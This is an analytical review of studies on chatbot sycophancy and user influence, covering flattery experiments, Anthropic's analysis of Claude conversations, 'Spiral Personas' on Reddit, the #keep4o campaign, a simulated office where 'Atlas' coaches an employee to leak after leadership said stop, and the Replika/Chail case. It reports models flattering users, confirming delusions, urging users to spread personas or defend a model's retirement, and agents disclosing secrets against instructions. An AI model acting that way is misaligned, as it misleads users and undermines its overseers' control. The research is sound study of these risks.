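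The 51% in the second row is weaker evidence than it looks. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so choosing at random would have cleared the poster half the time. When the models could answer freely, they approved in 56% of cases, which is not much further from chance. Individual replies are more revealing. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a branch. GPT-4o called the poster's intention to clean up commendable, while the top human answer explained that parks without bins expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

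For harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto documents, the models differed widely, although all of them had received the same statements. Qwen approved in 22% of its clear replies, Gemini in 25%, Claude in 29%, GPT-4o in 67% and DeepSeek-V3 in 71%. (The team ran these tests between March and August 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of the commercial ones.)

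### Imagined quarrels and real ones

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels taken from Reddit. In one, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. His sister-in-law cries for the rest of the day. Reddit readers judged the man to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o did not. Each participant read either GPT-4o's reassuring reply or a version rewritten to give Reddit's verdict. They then wrote a message to the other person in the quarrel and rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour.

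In the third experiment, people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified.

| Experiment | People | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
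| Imagined quarrel, with a warm or a neutral tone | 804 | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, with the reply credited to a person or an AI | 801 | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| A real quarrel, discussed live | 800 | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The table compares people who received agreement with people who received criticism. The experiments had neither a neutral adviser nor a group with no adviser, so they can't show how much agreement alone affected people. Some of the gap must come from chatbots telling people that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues explain that readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. That is a fair reason to leave them out, but the missing comparison still matters. If a balanced adviser in the live chats would have left people half a point less sure of themselves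 than the flattering one did, flattery did half the harm the table suggests.

The agreeable chatbot was also following an instruction, so for comparison the team gave the same conversations to GPT-4o and GPT-5 without the instruction. Both approved of users' actions about as often as the instructed chatbot did.

Effects were smallest for real quarrels, presumably because people know a good deal about their own lives that a chatbot can't argue away. The researchers asked for minor and ambiguous disputes, such as a partner upset about a visit to an ex's art show. This kept the experiment ethical, but nobody knows who was right, so a participant who left the chat more confident may have had good reason to be. The imagined quarrels at least had a crowd verdict for comparison.

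These experiments came closest to measuring behaviour when they had people write a message after an imagined quarrel. Of those who had read criticism, 75% apologised or admitted fault in the message, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. But the message went to a fictional relative, and nobody followed up the people with real quarrels to find out whether they made peace. The study is therefore good evidence for step 3 of the argument, that a chatbot's replies change what ordinary people conclude about themselves, but only suggestive evidence of what they go on to do.

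According to Stanford (2026), the researchers regard sycophancy as an urgent safety issue. Their case depends on how many people use chatbots. An effect of half a point on a seven-point scale is small, but an adviser used by hundreds of millions of people can make a great many apologies slightly less likely.

### Why people trusted the agreeable model

People rated the agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the critical ones. In the live chats they were 13% more willing to come back with a similar problem, and they rated the chatbot 8% higher for competence and 9% higher for integrity.

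Part of the explanation is that people like to think well of themselves and credit whoever helps them do so. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged an algorithm to be fairer when it decided in their favour. More worryingly, participants did not seem to notice that the chatbot was taking their side. About 7% of those who talked to the agreeable version described it, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the critical version. In the second experiment, agreement also had a larger effect on people who saw their adviser as more objective, although the researchers could not assign that impression at random.

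Warning people about the source didn't reduce the reply's influence. Participants who believed an AI had written it trusted it less than those who believed a person had, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much. A friendly tone didn't matter either. The influence came from the verdict, so a company that made its chatbot sound less gushing without changing its verdicts would probably achieve little.

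The agreeable chatbot also mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often than the other version did, and it invited the user to consider how that person might have felt in fewer than 10% of its replies. This may be why people became less willing to make amends, though the analysis was exploratory and the chatbots' instructions might explain the difference.

In all of these cases, people preferred a flatterer to a critic. Whether they would also prefer a flatterer to a kind and fair-minded adviser is an open question. The answer matters commercially because a company could sell a fair chatbot, but not one that tells everyone they behaved badly.

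### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on its consumer site between 12 and 19 December 2025. These conversations show ordinary use, whereas an experiment has to invent its chatbot or limit what people discuss.

They looked for what they call disempowerment, which takes three forms. In reality distortion, a conversation leaves someone with less accurate beliefs. In value judgement distortion, it leads them to judge right and wrong in a way that doesn't reflect their own values. In action distortion, it leads them to act against those values.

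The team could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was the kind that could have these effects. Suppose someone asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and sends it word for word. The conversation has potential for action distortion because Claude chose the words for a decision that depends on the user's values. If the message says what the user meant, no harm follows. If the user later tells Claude that they regret it and that it didn't sound like them, the researchers count the distortion as actual.

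Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as requests for computer code, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation's potential for every kind of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe, and looked for signs of actual distortion where the potential was moderate or severe. To protect privacy, the researchers worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations.

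The first filter also removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, because the team did not think Claude should empower such people. The remaining conversations are largely free of misuse, though one group still included help with fraud. Most of the remaining users wanted advice, comfort or a well-worded text.

### How often it happened

The first column of figures comes from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

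| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.41% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.48% | 0.048% | None found |
| Actions | 0.88% | 0.017% | 0.018% |

The last column covers conversations with moderate or severe potential, so its figure for actions can exceed the figure for severe potential alone. In about a tenth of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. For actions, about one in fifty showed signs of actual distortion.

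These shares are small, but they apply to a very large number of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day behaved as Claude did, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs.

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software. Software conversations were far more common, which lowers the overall rates.

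In the summaries, Claude distorted users' beliefs most often through sycophantic validation and rarely through outright invention. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. Users described glances, emoji and the timing of replies, and Claude told them with great confidence that they were loved. On questions of value, it called partners toxic or narcissistic after hearing only one side. When it wrote romantic messages for users, it sometimes told them how many hours to wait before sending them. In some of the most severe cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted or had a divine identity, which resembled the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues found in chat logs.

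People other than the user often bear part of the harm. A spouse whom Claude has diagnosed as a narcissist has no chance to respond, and the person who receives a scripted love letter doesn't know Claude wrote it.

These rates are best read as orders of magnitude, because they depend on classifiers that make mistakes. On 50 conversations that a person had also rated, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Being within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it treats "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Small errors also have a large effect on the rates of rare events. Severe cases of reality distortion make up about 1% of the conversations that passed the first filter, so if the classifier had wrongly marked just one in 200 of those conversations as severe, about half of the severe cases would be mistakes. The first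 filter made errors in the other direction, removing roughly 12% of the conversations it should have kept.

### What users rated highly

Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on more than 500,000 conversations with Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated thumbs-up more often than average. This would be a problem for a developer that used such ratings as a reward signal, as OpenAI did before its April 2025 update.

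The pattern reversed where there were signs that someone's actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, and ratings fell well below average. This is partly a result of the method, because regret was one of the signs. But people who had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it still rated the conversation more highly than average.

The exception makes sense, since a person who sends a message and loses a friend finds out that something went wrong, but nothing comparable alerts someone who wrongly believes that colleagues are plotting against them. Waiting longer before asking for a rating would therefore help with regretted messages but not with lasting false beliefs.

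A rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to the new models, because it continued for months rather than happening all at once. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or complaints about simple failures may have become rarer, so that other conversations made up a larger share of those rated.

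The team also tested whether Anthropic's training rewards this behaviour. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit it and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each. A preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, then picked the reply it rated highest from increasingly large sets of candidates. The share of disempowering replies among its picks changed little as the sets grew, which suggests that the preference model did not strongly favour or penalise them.

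So this preference model, unlike raw user approval, does not seem to push Claude towards the behaviour. It doesn't correct the behaviour either, so a tendency already in the model would survive. The candidates came from a model that had finished its training, so the test can't show where the tendency first came from. The AI that graded the replies also sometimes judged near-identical ones differently.

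That grader counted a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering, but not a reply that sent users back to their own values. Cheng and colleagues would disagree. Their model of a good adviser is the Reddit reader who tells the poster plainly that he was wrong, yet a user who relied on Claude for such verdicts would count towards Sharma and colleagues' figures for value judgement distortion. Both teams think a chatbot shouldn't simply take the user's side, but they differ on whether it should replace flattery with an honest verdict or with no verdict at all, and only some of the conversations in the Claude study would count as harmful on both views.

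### They asked for it

Anthropic's summary contains a serious objection to treating all this as harm that begins in the model: users "are not being passively manipulated". They asked Claude whether they were wrong, what to do and what to write, and usually accepted the answer with little resistance. In the conversations about beliefs, the most common pattern was that users looked for confirmation, received it and built further claims on it. Anthropic concludes that people were giving up their judgement voluntarily and Claude was going along with it, so reducing sycophancy would be necessary but not enough.

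If that is right, the user's wish looks like the origin of the harm, and the model only supplied what was in demand.

It can be hard to tell users who want agreement from users who want an honest opinion, because both can type the same words. People ask "Am I wrong?" when they are fishing for reassurance and also when they really are in doubt. Allan Brooks asked ChatGPT for dozens of reality checks, and a classifier could easily have recorded each one as seeking validation. The participants who called a flattering chatbot unbiased believed they had received an outside opinion, so they hadn't chosen to get agreement instead.

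The live-chat experiment gives more direct evidence because it assigned participants to one of two chatbots at random. Many of them probably hoped to hear that they had been in the right, but on average the two groups wanted this equally, and they still came away with different views of their own behaviour. Step 5 of the argument can therefore be true even if every user came looking for support.

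Advice is normally still the adviser's doing, even when the client wanted it. Patients ask doctors for antibiotics they don't need, and a doctor who always agrees helps cause the overuse, as the patients do. Relatedly, Sharma and colleagues note that medicine trains doctors in ethics because patients depend on them so heavily.

Some of the conversations don't fit the objection. When users described quarrels with a husband or wife, Claude often told them with complete certainty that they were living with an abuser. If they hesitated or added context in their partner's favour, Claude typically treated their doubts as a sign that they were playing down the abuse. A model that merely gave people what they asked for would have softened its judgment. This looks more like a chatbot's influence on itself, which Mehta and colleagues found in delusional conversations.

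The objection is strongest for scripted messages. Someone who asks for a text to send to an ex, gets a competent one and sends it has used a writing assistant as intended. If they later regret it, it is hard to say what the model did wrong, other than not asking whether they were sure. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. Most of the conversations with potential to distort actions involved scripted messages, and in these the user's request explains more of the outcome than any tendency in Claude does.

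Anthropic says it trains its models to give balanced advice in these situations and that no training is completely effective. When a model confirms a user's beliefs instead, Anthropic therefore didn't intend it, even if the user was eager for it.

### What one conversation can't show

Sharma and colleagues could see only individual conversations, so they knew what a user did afterwards only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it. Because most people who regret a message presumably don't tell the chatbot that wrote it, the team regards its figures for actual distortion as a likely lower bound. But the classifier may also have flagged some conversations wrongly, and with events this rare, even a few false positives could outnumber the cases it missed.

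The method also can't establish who was right. If a user describes a controlling husband and Claude agrees that he is abusive, Claude may be encouraging a distorted belief or may be the first to tell a frightened person the truth. The transcript can look the same either way. The classifier judged whether Claude was more certain than the evidence allowed. That is a reasonable test of Claude's behavior, but it doesn't reliably show whether the user ended up with a false belief.

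The rates also can't be converted into numbers of people. A rate of one conversation in 1,300 with severe potential for distorted beliefs could mean that many users have such a conversation occasionally, or that a small group has them every day. In the second case, fewer people would be affected, but much more seriously. That is plausible, because severe potential was more common among users who seemed vulnerable, attached to Claude or dependent on it. To distinguish the two cases, the researchers would have had to follow the same users over many conversations, which their privacy rules did not allow.

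## Users who act on a model's behalf

Most people who took Claude's advice about a husband or a text message were handling their own affairs. Some users instead act for the chatbot, or for what it has told them it wants, as James did when he spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. These cases come closest to what Armstrong feared from an oracle, that it would get things done by persuading people to do them. They are easy to misread, because a user can serve a chatbot's apparent aims even if the chatbot has none.

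### Awakened chatbots

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Adele Lopez (2025) investigated what chatbots were getting their most absorbed users to do. She looked through hundreds of accounts, perhaps thousands, mostly on Reddit, and recorded 115 cases. She worked by hand because an AI assistant might tamper with the results.

In a typical case, someone announces that their ChatGPT has "awakened" as a persona, a named character that the model maintains across conversations. The user's posts gradually shift from their old interests to texts written largely by the model and signed by both. One user commented, "We are being used as copy and paste bots." Users also carry messages between personas. In one such exchange, the chatbots switched to base64, a standard code that writes text as letters and digits, which their users probably could not follow. Lopez decoded the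 exchange and found a doctrine of non-violence and a schedule for posting on social media.

Lopez's follow-up, CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), reports that in about 30% of cases the user and the persona start a project, which can involve:

- seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot;
- spores, files that describe one persona in enough detail to restart it, often in another company's model;
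- manifestos about spirals, recursion and consciousness, many of them openly meant to end up in the training data of later models;
- arguments for AI rights, such as a right to memory and a right to refuse.

Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas because spirals come up so often. She calls the relationship parasitic when it harms the user, and points out that a parasite doesn't need intentions.

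She found almost nothing like this before January 2025, then a surge at the start of April. The surge came too early to be explained by the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew at the end of that month, and slightly too early for the memory feature of 10 April, which some users credited. She suspects the update of 27 March, whose date matches GG, the version that OpenAI went back to. Nearly every case she traced began with ChatGPT, probably GPT-4o. She thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model to produce a persona unprompted, though other companies' models would adopt one when given a seed. She dates the decline from August, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. By March 2026, about half of the accounts she was following had stopped posting this material.

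When a rise and a fall both follow changes to one model, that is decent evidence that the model mattered. But Reddit crazes can also start and stop abruptly, and nobody has measured how quickly people usually drop an intense online hobby.

### What a trawl through Reddit can miss

Lopez mostly saw what people chose to post. She found few full transcripts, and in those the user had often started with a seed, which amounts to asking for the persona. This fits poorly with her impression that the behaviour usually arose by itself.

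Looking only at public posts can also make personas seem far keener to spread than they are. Suppose a million conversations contain such a persona, and in 1% of them it suggests posting something. If 30% of those users follow the suggestion, and one in a thousand of the rest post without it, Reddit receives 3,000 posts of the first kind and 990 of the second. Three quarters of the visible personas would then be recruiting, although 99% of all personas never did. (These numbers are invented.)

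Her estimate of the total, from about 2,000 people to tens of thousands, and her view that most cases harm the user are both guesses. She gives no figures for the second claim, and one reader asked whether it rested on anything more than anecdote. Elsewhere in the comments, she said she had tried to write that most instances were not harmful but couldn't honestly do so.

In a comment on *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, nostalgebraist objected that Lopez describes strange texts that seem to infect people but hardly asks what those people believe. Someone who thought that a sentient being was in trouble, and that posting odd text on Reddit would help, might well post it out of misguided altruism. An account of Christianity would be just as unhelpful if it treated the Bible as an infectious text and never mentioned what Christians believe.

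Lopez replied that a parasite is still a parasite even if its host has good motives, and that many users were also acting on an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had "seeded and reinforced". Another reader thought "reinforced" was more accurate, because people who fall into this often already feel unrecognised.

Nostalgebraist is probably right about the users' motives, but the model can still be partly responsible for what they do. The obvious source of the idea that ChatGPT contains a suffering mind is ChatGPT itself, and the chatbots in the logs that Moore and colleagues studied often made such claims. A user may act out of kindness, but a model's false claim can direct that kindness into months of writing manifestos. Lopez, however, takes seriously the possibility that some personas have interests of their own. If they do, arguing for their rights is reasonable,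 and only the deception and the damage to users would count as harm.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users began protesting within hours under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), two researchers read 1,482 English-language posts made by 381 accounts from 6 to 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described relying on it for work, and 6% did both. One user wrote of a persona, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others were angrier about the lack of choice than about the loss. Of the posts that described the change in words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% demanded rights or a say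 in the decision, compared with 15% of those that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so Lai treats the contrast as only suggestive.

OpenAI's second withdrawal of GPT-4o lasted. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the model would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer versions had more personality and better support for creative work, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given the size of ChatGPT's audience, that was still some hundreds of thousands of people. Software developers could keep using an older version of GPT-4o, but four days after the retirement OpenAI also ended their access to the later version that ChatGPT's users knew.

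Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign through both withdrawals and collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts. Posting peaked around the February retirement. Wu used GPT-4o mini to sort the posts by content. Among those that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or a relationship, 31% the way it talked and 29% users' rights. (A post could count under two headings.) The most common demand was that OpenAI explain and answer for its decisions, slightly ahead of the demand to keep the model. About 6% of the readable posts called for rights or better treatment for humans, users or AI, so the share calling for AI rights was smaller. Wu has so far checked the sorting only for the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts.

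Some people at OpenAI suspected that GPT-4o had contributed to its own defence. According to CivAI, an employee who posts as "roon" wrote that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the private messages asking for its return, and called this "a bit hair raising". Lopez at first thought the model was lucky to have such devoted supporters, but is now less sure that luck explains their devotion.

The messages are weaker evidence than they seem that GPT-4o prompted users to campaign for it. People who let a chatbot write their emails will also let it write their complaints, and GPT-4o had written its own eulogy when OpenAI asked for one. Stronger evidence would show that it proposed the campaign to users who hadn't thought of it, but no study has looked for this. Neither Lai nor Wu separated posts written by a model from the rest.

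The campaign can also be explained without a persuasive chatbot. Users have protested in much the same way against changes to Twitter and Reddit, which can't plead for themselves. The campaigners also differed from the users in Lopez's cases, who often moved a persona to another company's model, the easiest way to keep it going. The campaigners wanted GPT-4o itself and a say in the matter. They seldom discussed moving, and alternatives were the main subject of just 2% of the posts that Wu could classify.

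Still, GPT-4o's manner clearly contributed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that people objected partly to its successor's colder personality. *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, a 2026 study of several GPT generations, tested that complaint clinically and did not find that the newer models had lost empathy. The study also mentions a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's feelings can lead them to fight its retirement. That could happen without any plan if a developer rewards a warm manner, users grow attached, and they then resist when the developer wants to switch the model off. GPT-4o was also the model most often involved in the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied, so keeping it available exposed both its admirers and other people to harm.

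### Atlas and Jenny

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated office in which an AI model coached an employee to disclose confidential information. Unlike in the previous two cases, which nobody controlled, the researchers controlled nearly everything about the setting. The models worked as agents with access to files, email and the messaging service Slack. The experiment is therefore a comparison case rather than an example of a chatbot that can only talk, though the model still relied on a person for the decisive act.

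In the main transcript, Claude Opus 4.5 plays "Atlas", an assistant to a fictional safety team at Anthropic. Its instructions are to do the right thing even when that is hard. Anthropic is about to announce that a new model, Claude 5, withstands a known attack in which someone fills a prompt with examples of an AI obeying harmful requests. According to the release materials, Claude 5 withstands 150 examples, but Atlas finds an older test in which the attack worked after 15.

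Atlas raises this with the head of evaluations, the team lead and finally the company's leadership, who reply that they have seen the files and are confident in the result. Atlas accepts the decision. Then Claude 5 launches, the head of evaluations resigns and the old test results disappear from the shared drive. Atlas tries to email outside auditors, but the system blocks the message. Atlas looks at a Slack channel shared by several AI companies, which AI assistants can read but not post in.

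That leaves Jenny, a junior researcher. In reasoning she can't see, Atlas lists her among its "human allies" and describes her as "scared but possibly willing to act". It sends her a link to the evidence, tells her that other companies are relying on the false figure, and lists ways a human could get the information out. When outside researchers start asking about the result, it remarks that a question from her would "fit naturally". It also warns her about the risk to her job and says it isn't asking her to be a whistleblower. Jenny asks for help wording a question so that it won't look like whistleblowing. Atlas drafts it, and she posts it.

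The reasons Atlas gave were all about the misleading safety claim. Lynch and colleagues see real moral conflict in its reasoning rather than calculated manipulation, and they consider its concern legitimate. They object that, after leadership had told it to stop, Atlas tried to send confidential material outside the company and then equipped Jenny, a hesitant employee, to do so. Jenny would have faced any consequences.

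The researchers ran the scenario 20 times on each of 13 models. They had no reliable automatic way to detect coaching, so the rates count only runs in which the model itself sent confidential information outside without permission.

| Model | Runs with a disclosure, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 | 1 each |
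| Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, Kimi K2.6 | 0 |

In total, there were nine disclosures in 260 runs. Opus 4.5, which coached Jenny in the main transcript, made none of them, partly because the team had revised the script. It made more disclosures in earlier versions, where the human go-between was more active. Coaching also occurred in runs with Opus 4.6. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro went further by emailing a journalist and telling Jenny to delete their conversation. Opus 4.7 once refused to give Jenny a record of what it had seen, saying this would be using her to keep pursuing a matter it had agreed to drop.

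Lynch and colleagues warn that they went looking for failures. They ran scenarios and adjusted the details to suit particular models until something interesting happened, so the rates are a poor guide to how often this would occur in real offices, and a low rate may only mean that nobody found the right script for that model. Another AI model played Jenny and all her colleagues. Its instructions forbade it to suggest leaking, which strengthens the case that the idea came from Atlas, but some of its lines closely followed wording in the script. The experiment shows what a model will write to a frightened employee, but not whether a real employee would have posted anything.

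### A goal, a chain letter, a role or an attachment

Atlas changed its method whenever something blocked it, going from leadership to email, from email to the shared channel, and from the channel to Jenny. Such behaviour makes it reasonable to speak of a goal. A chain letter doesn't adapt this way. It carries the same request to every reader, and the versions that more people copy become more common, whether or not anybody intended that.

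Even for Atlas, it is unclear how far the goal was the model's own. Its instructions gave it a conscience, and the plot cast it in the familiar role of the lone insider who knows the truth. A model that builds on whatever story it is in, as McGregor thought Bing did with Roose, might just be playing that role. Opus 4.7's refusal shows that the plot didn't force the outcome, but Opus 4.7 may also have been playing a role, that of the loyal employee.

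The evidence of a goal is weaker for Spiral Personas. Lopez points out that personas belonging to unrelated users settle on the same themes, and that some appear to be deliberately trying to spread. But those users were mostly talking to the same model, so a shared disposition could explain the shared themes. Anthropic has found that when Claude Opus 4 talks to itself, the conversation tends to drift into spirals and gratitude, even with no user to recruit. One of Lopez's readers compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already fold that way. Lopez thinks the most likely explanation is a pattern that spreads without anyone intending it, through personas that are mostly not malicious.

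Raymond Douglas develops that idea in *Persona Parasitology*. In his account, what spreads is a pattern of text and behaviour, and the persona is only a symptom of it. A gentle persona with no deceptive intent can therefore still belong to a pattern that spreads at its users' expense. Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear, some suited to long private relationships and others to rapid posting. If everything still looked alike in late 2026, he wrote, this would count against strong selection. Half of Lopez's accounts were silent by March, so there may be too few copies left to test the prediction.

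The decline counts against the chain-letter explanation. Seeds stayed online after August, and about half of those Lopez tried still worked on GPT-5. If most cases had spread through seeds, new ones should have kept appearing on other models. The decline suggests instead that GPT-4o had been producing most cases without seeds.

Other attempts at spreading have done no better. *Mind Viruses* (2026) examined a chain letter on a forum where AI agents post, which told each agent to copy the full invitation into all its future posts and save the rule in its memory. Seven bots wrote most of the posts, the activity died down when they stopped, and the message never travelled more than one step from its source. Spreading through the training data of later models, as the manifestos would, also looks slow. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave a model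 a persona or belief and trained each new model on its predecessor's output. In most cases, repeating the process did not make the trait stronger.

A more ordinary possibility is that training for approval produced the personas, as it produced the flattery. One reader of Douglas's post argued that vaguely spiritual prose is common in training data and fascinates some people, so a model rewarded for engagement would learn to produce it for them. The personas would then be role-play that the model sometimes starts, and this explanation fits the timing as well as any other.

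Researchers could separate these explanations with simulated users, much as they have done for delusions. Two variations would be especially informative.

| Explanation | The user never mentions AI minds | The user refuses to post anything |
|---|---|---|
| A goal in the model | The persona appears anyway and asks for help | It looks for another way to be kept or spread |
| Spread without a goal | A few conversations contain a request to post | It repeats the request or drops it |
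| Role-play that users invite | The chatbot behaves normally | It follows the user into a different story |
| Attachment | The chatbot asks for nothing | There is no request to refuse, and some real users would campaign anyway |

Testing the explanation in the last row requires real users, because simulated ones can't become attached. Researchers could withdraw two equally popular models, one warm and one plain, and compare the protests. More than one explanation may also apply to the same person. For example, someone can invite a role, grow fond of the resulting character, and then pass on its seed because its messages include a request to do so.

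The best evidence about the events of 2025 is OpenAI's existing records of the conversations behind Lopez's cases and the #keep4o posts, which would show whether the user or GPT-4o first suggested telling anyone else.

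## Whether the distinction between misuse and misalignment survives

In the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, it is unusually clear who suggested what first, because a court went through his messages. Police arrested Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas morning 2021. He was carrying a loaded crossbow and told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on the app Replika, according to the BBC's *How a chatbot encouraged a man who wanted to kill the Queen*.

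Chail planned to kill the Queen before he started using his Replika companion. In *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), the judge found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021. Chail ordered the crossbow on 9 November and joined Replika on 2 December. He said that he mainly wanted to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre.

On 5 December he told Sarai that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. It replied, "Absolutely I do." When he wrote on 17 December that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this "very wise". On 22 December he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned. Sarai reassured him, and he booked a train ticket to Windsor the same day. But on 11 December, when he said he would probably die achieving his purpose, Sarai had said that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live.

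Chail surrendered as soon as an officer challenged him. He later told police that he had remembered what Sarai said about living, and Hilliard accepted that this was why he gave up the plan. Sarai's encouragement and its remarks about living may well have come from the same tendency, since a devoted partner in a love story might say either.

It is hard to say how much the encouragement mattered. Two psychiatrists who disagreed about whether Chail was psychotic both thought it could have strengthened his intentions. Chail told one of them that the hope of being united with Sarai after death was a big part of his motivation. Hilliard concluded that Chail was psychotic by Christmas but had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill, and sentenced him to nine years. Chail already had a weapon and a target when he met Sarai, so the chatbot probably affected his resolve, and perhaps his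 timing, more than his goal.

### Mixtures and mistakes

Google DeepMind's scheme keeps misuse and misalignment as separate areas but lets a case belong to both, in which case developers should start by combining the remedies for each. For Chail, this looks easy. He had the murderous intent, and the model praised it, presumably against its maker's wishes. (Replika's maker, whose website advertised "the AI companion who cares", had not responded to the BBC when it published its report.)

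The misuse half fits less well than it seems to, because Chail hardly used Sarai for anything his plan required. He asked about timing, and his journal mentions Sarai saying that the target would be at a castle, but otherwise he confided in it. Restricting dangerous capabilities wouldn't have helped either, since a chatbot doesn't need any to tell a man that his plan is wise. Describing the case as a mixture of misuse and misalignment makes more sense for single messages than for the whole relationship. His question about going earlier was a request for help with an attack, but when he asked on 13 December whether he was mad or delusional, he may have wanted a real answer, and Sarai told him it didn't think he was.

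One could also call such harms mistakes, on the grounds that the model doesn't know it is doing harm. This is plausible for a companion app in 2021. Sarai had suggested role play on 9 December, and a simple model might have treated an assassin as another character in it.

In Google DeepMind's scheme, however, a mistake depends on something outside the system. Chail told Sarai, his Replika chatbot, who his target was and that he expected to die, so the information was in the conversation. The model either couldn't use it or had no tendency to. Under the scheme, more capable models should also make fewer mistakes, yet GPT-4o, which was far more capable than the Replika of 2021, flattered people with obvious delusions. In the tests by Aquilina and colleagues, the weaker models noticed a deluded user's distress when asked about it but still confirmed the delusions. "Mistake" may be an accurate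 label for Sarai's behavior, but it is becoming less accurate for newer models.

### Dropping the split

Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research done at OpenAI. Once AI systems act as agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to go and do something harmful, and what follows looks much like what would happen if the AI had set out to do it on its own. Developers can also use many of the same tools to watch for misbehaving models and misbehaving users. Checking whether a model will suddenly change its behaviour under rare conditions is similar to looking for a backdoor that an attacker has planted.

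Ngo also thinks the distinction is a poor guide to policy. Terrorists and armies that build biological weapons with AI are both misusing it. But someone worried about terrorists might want to keep models closed, while someone worried about armies might want open models to help with defence, since a state will have its own models anyway.

Ngo suggests replacing the categories of misuse and misalignment with the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs that tries to grab power illegitimately. In this view, it usually doesn't matter whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

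Chail and Sarai fit Ngo's idea of a coalition poorly. Chail had a wider ideology about destroying old empires, but nothing suggests that Sarai was pursuing it, and Sarai told him to live. The idea is even less useful when the user is the victim, as Adam Raine was. Ngo designed it for power grabs, so these cases only limit how widely it applies.

The argument about agents is also weaker when the model can only talk. Ngo says that misuse and misalignment look alike "except for the very first bit", when somebody decides to do harm. An agent then acts on its own for a long time, but a chatbot's user still has to do everything, so how the user came to want the harm is a large part of what an investigator needs to know. Ngo's point about shared tools holds up better, because software that flagged a message about assassinating the Queen would be useful whether the user or the chatbot had raised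 the idea.

AI researcher David Krueger criticizes a closely related distinction, between accident and misuse. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he argues that calling an AI catastrophe an accident absolves the people who built the system. ("X-risk" means existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or future.) He thinks the word suggests that nobody could have foreseen the disaster, whereas a known side effect is not an accident. He also thinks it encourages people to believe that developers only need to be more careful, when competition is pushing them to be less careful.

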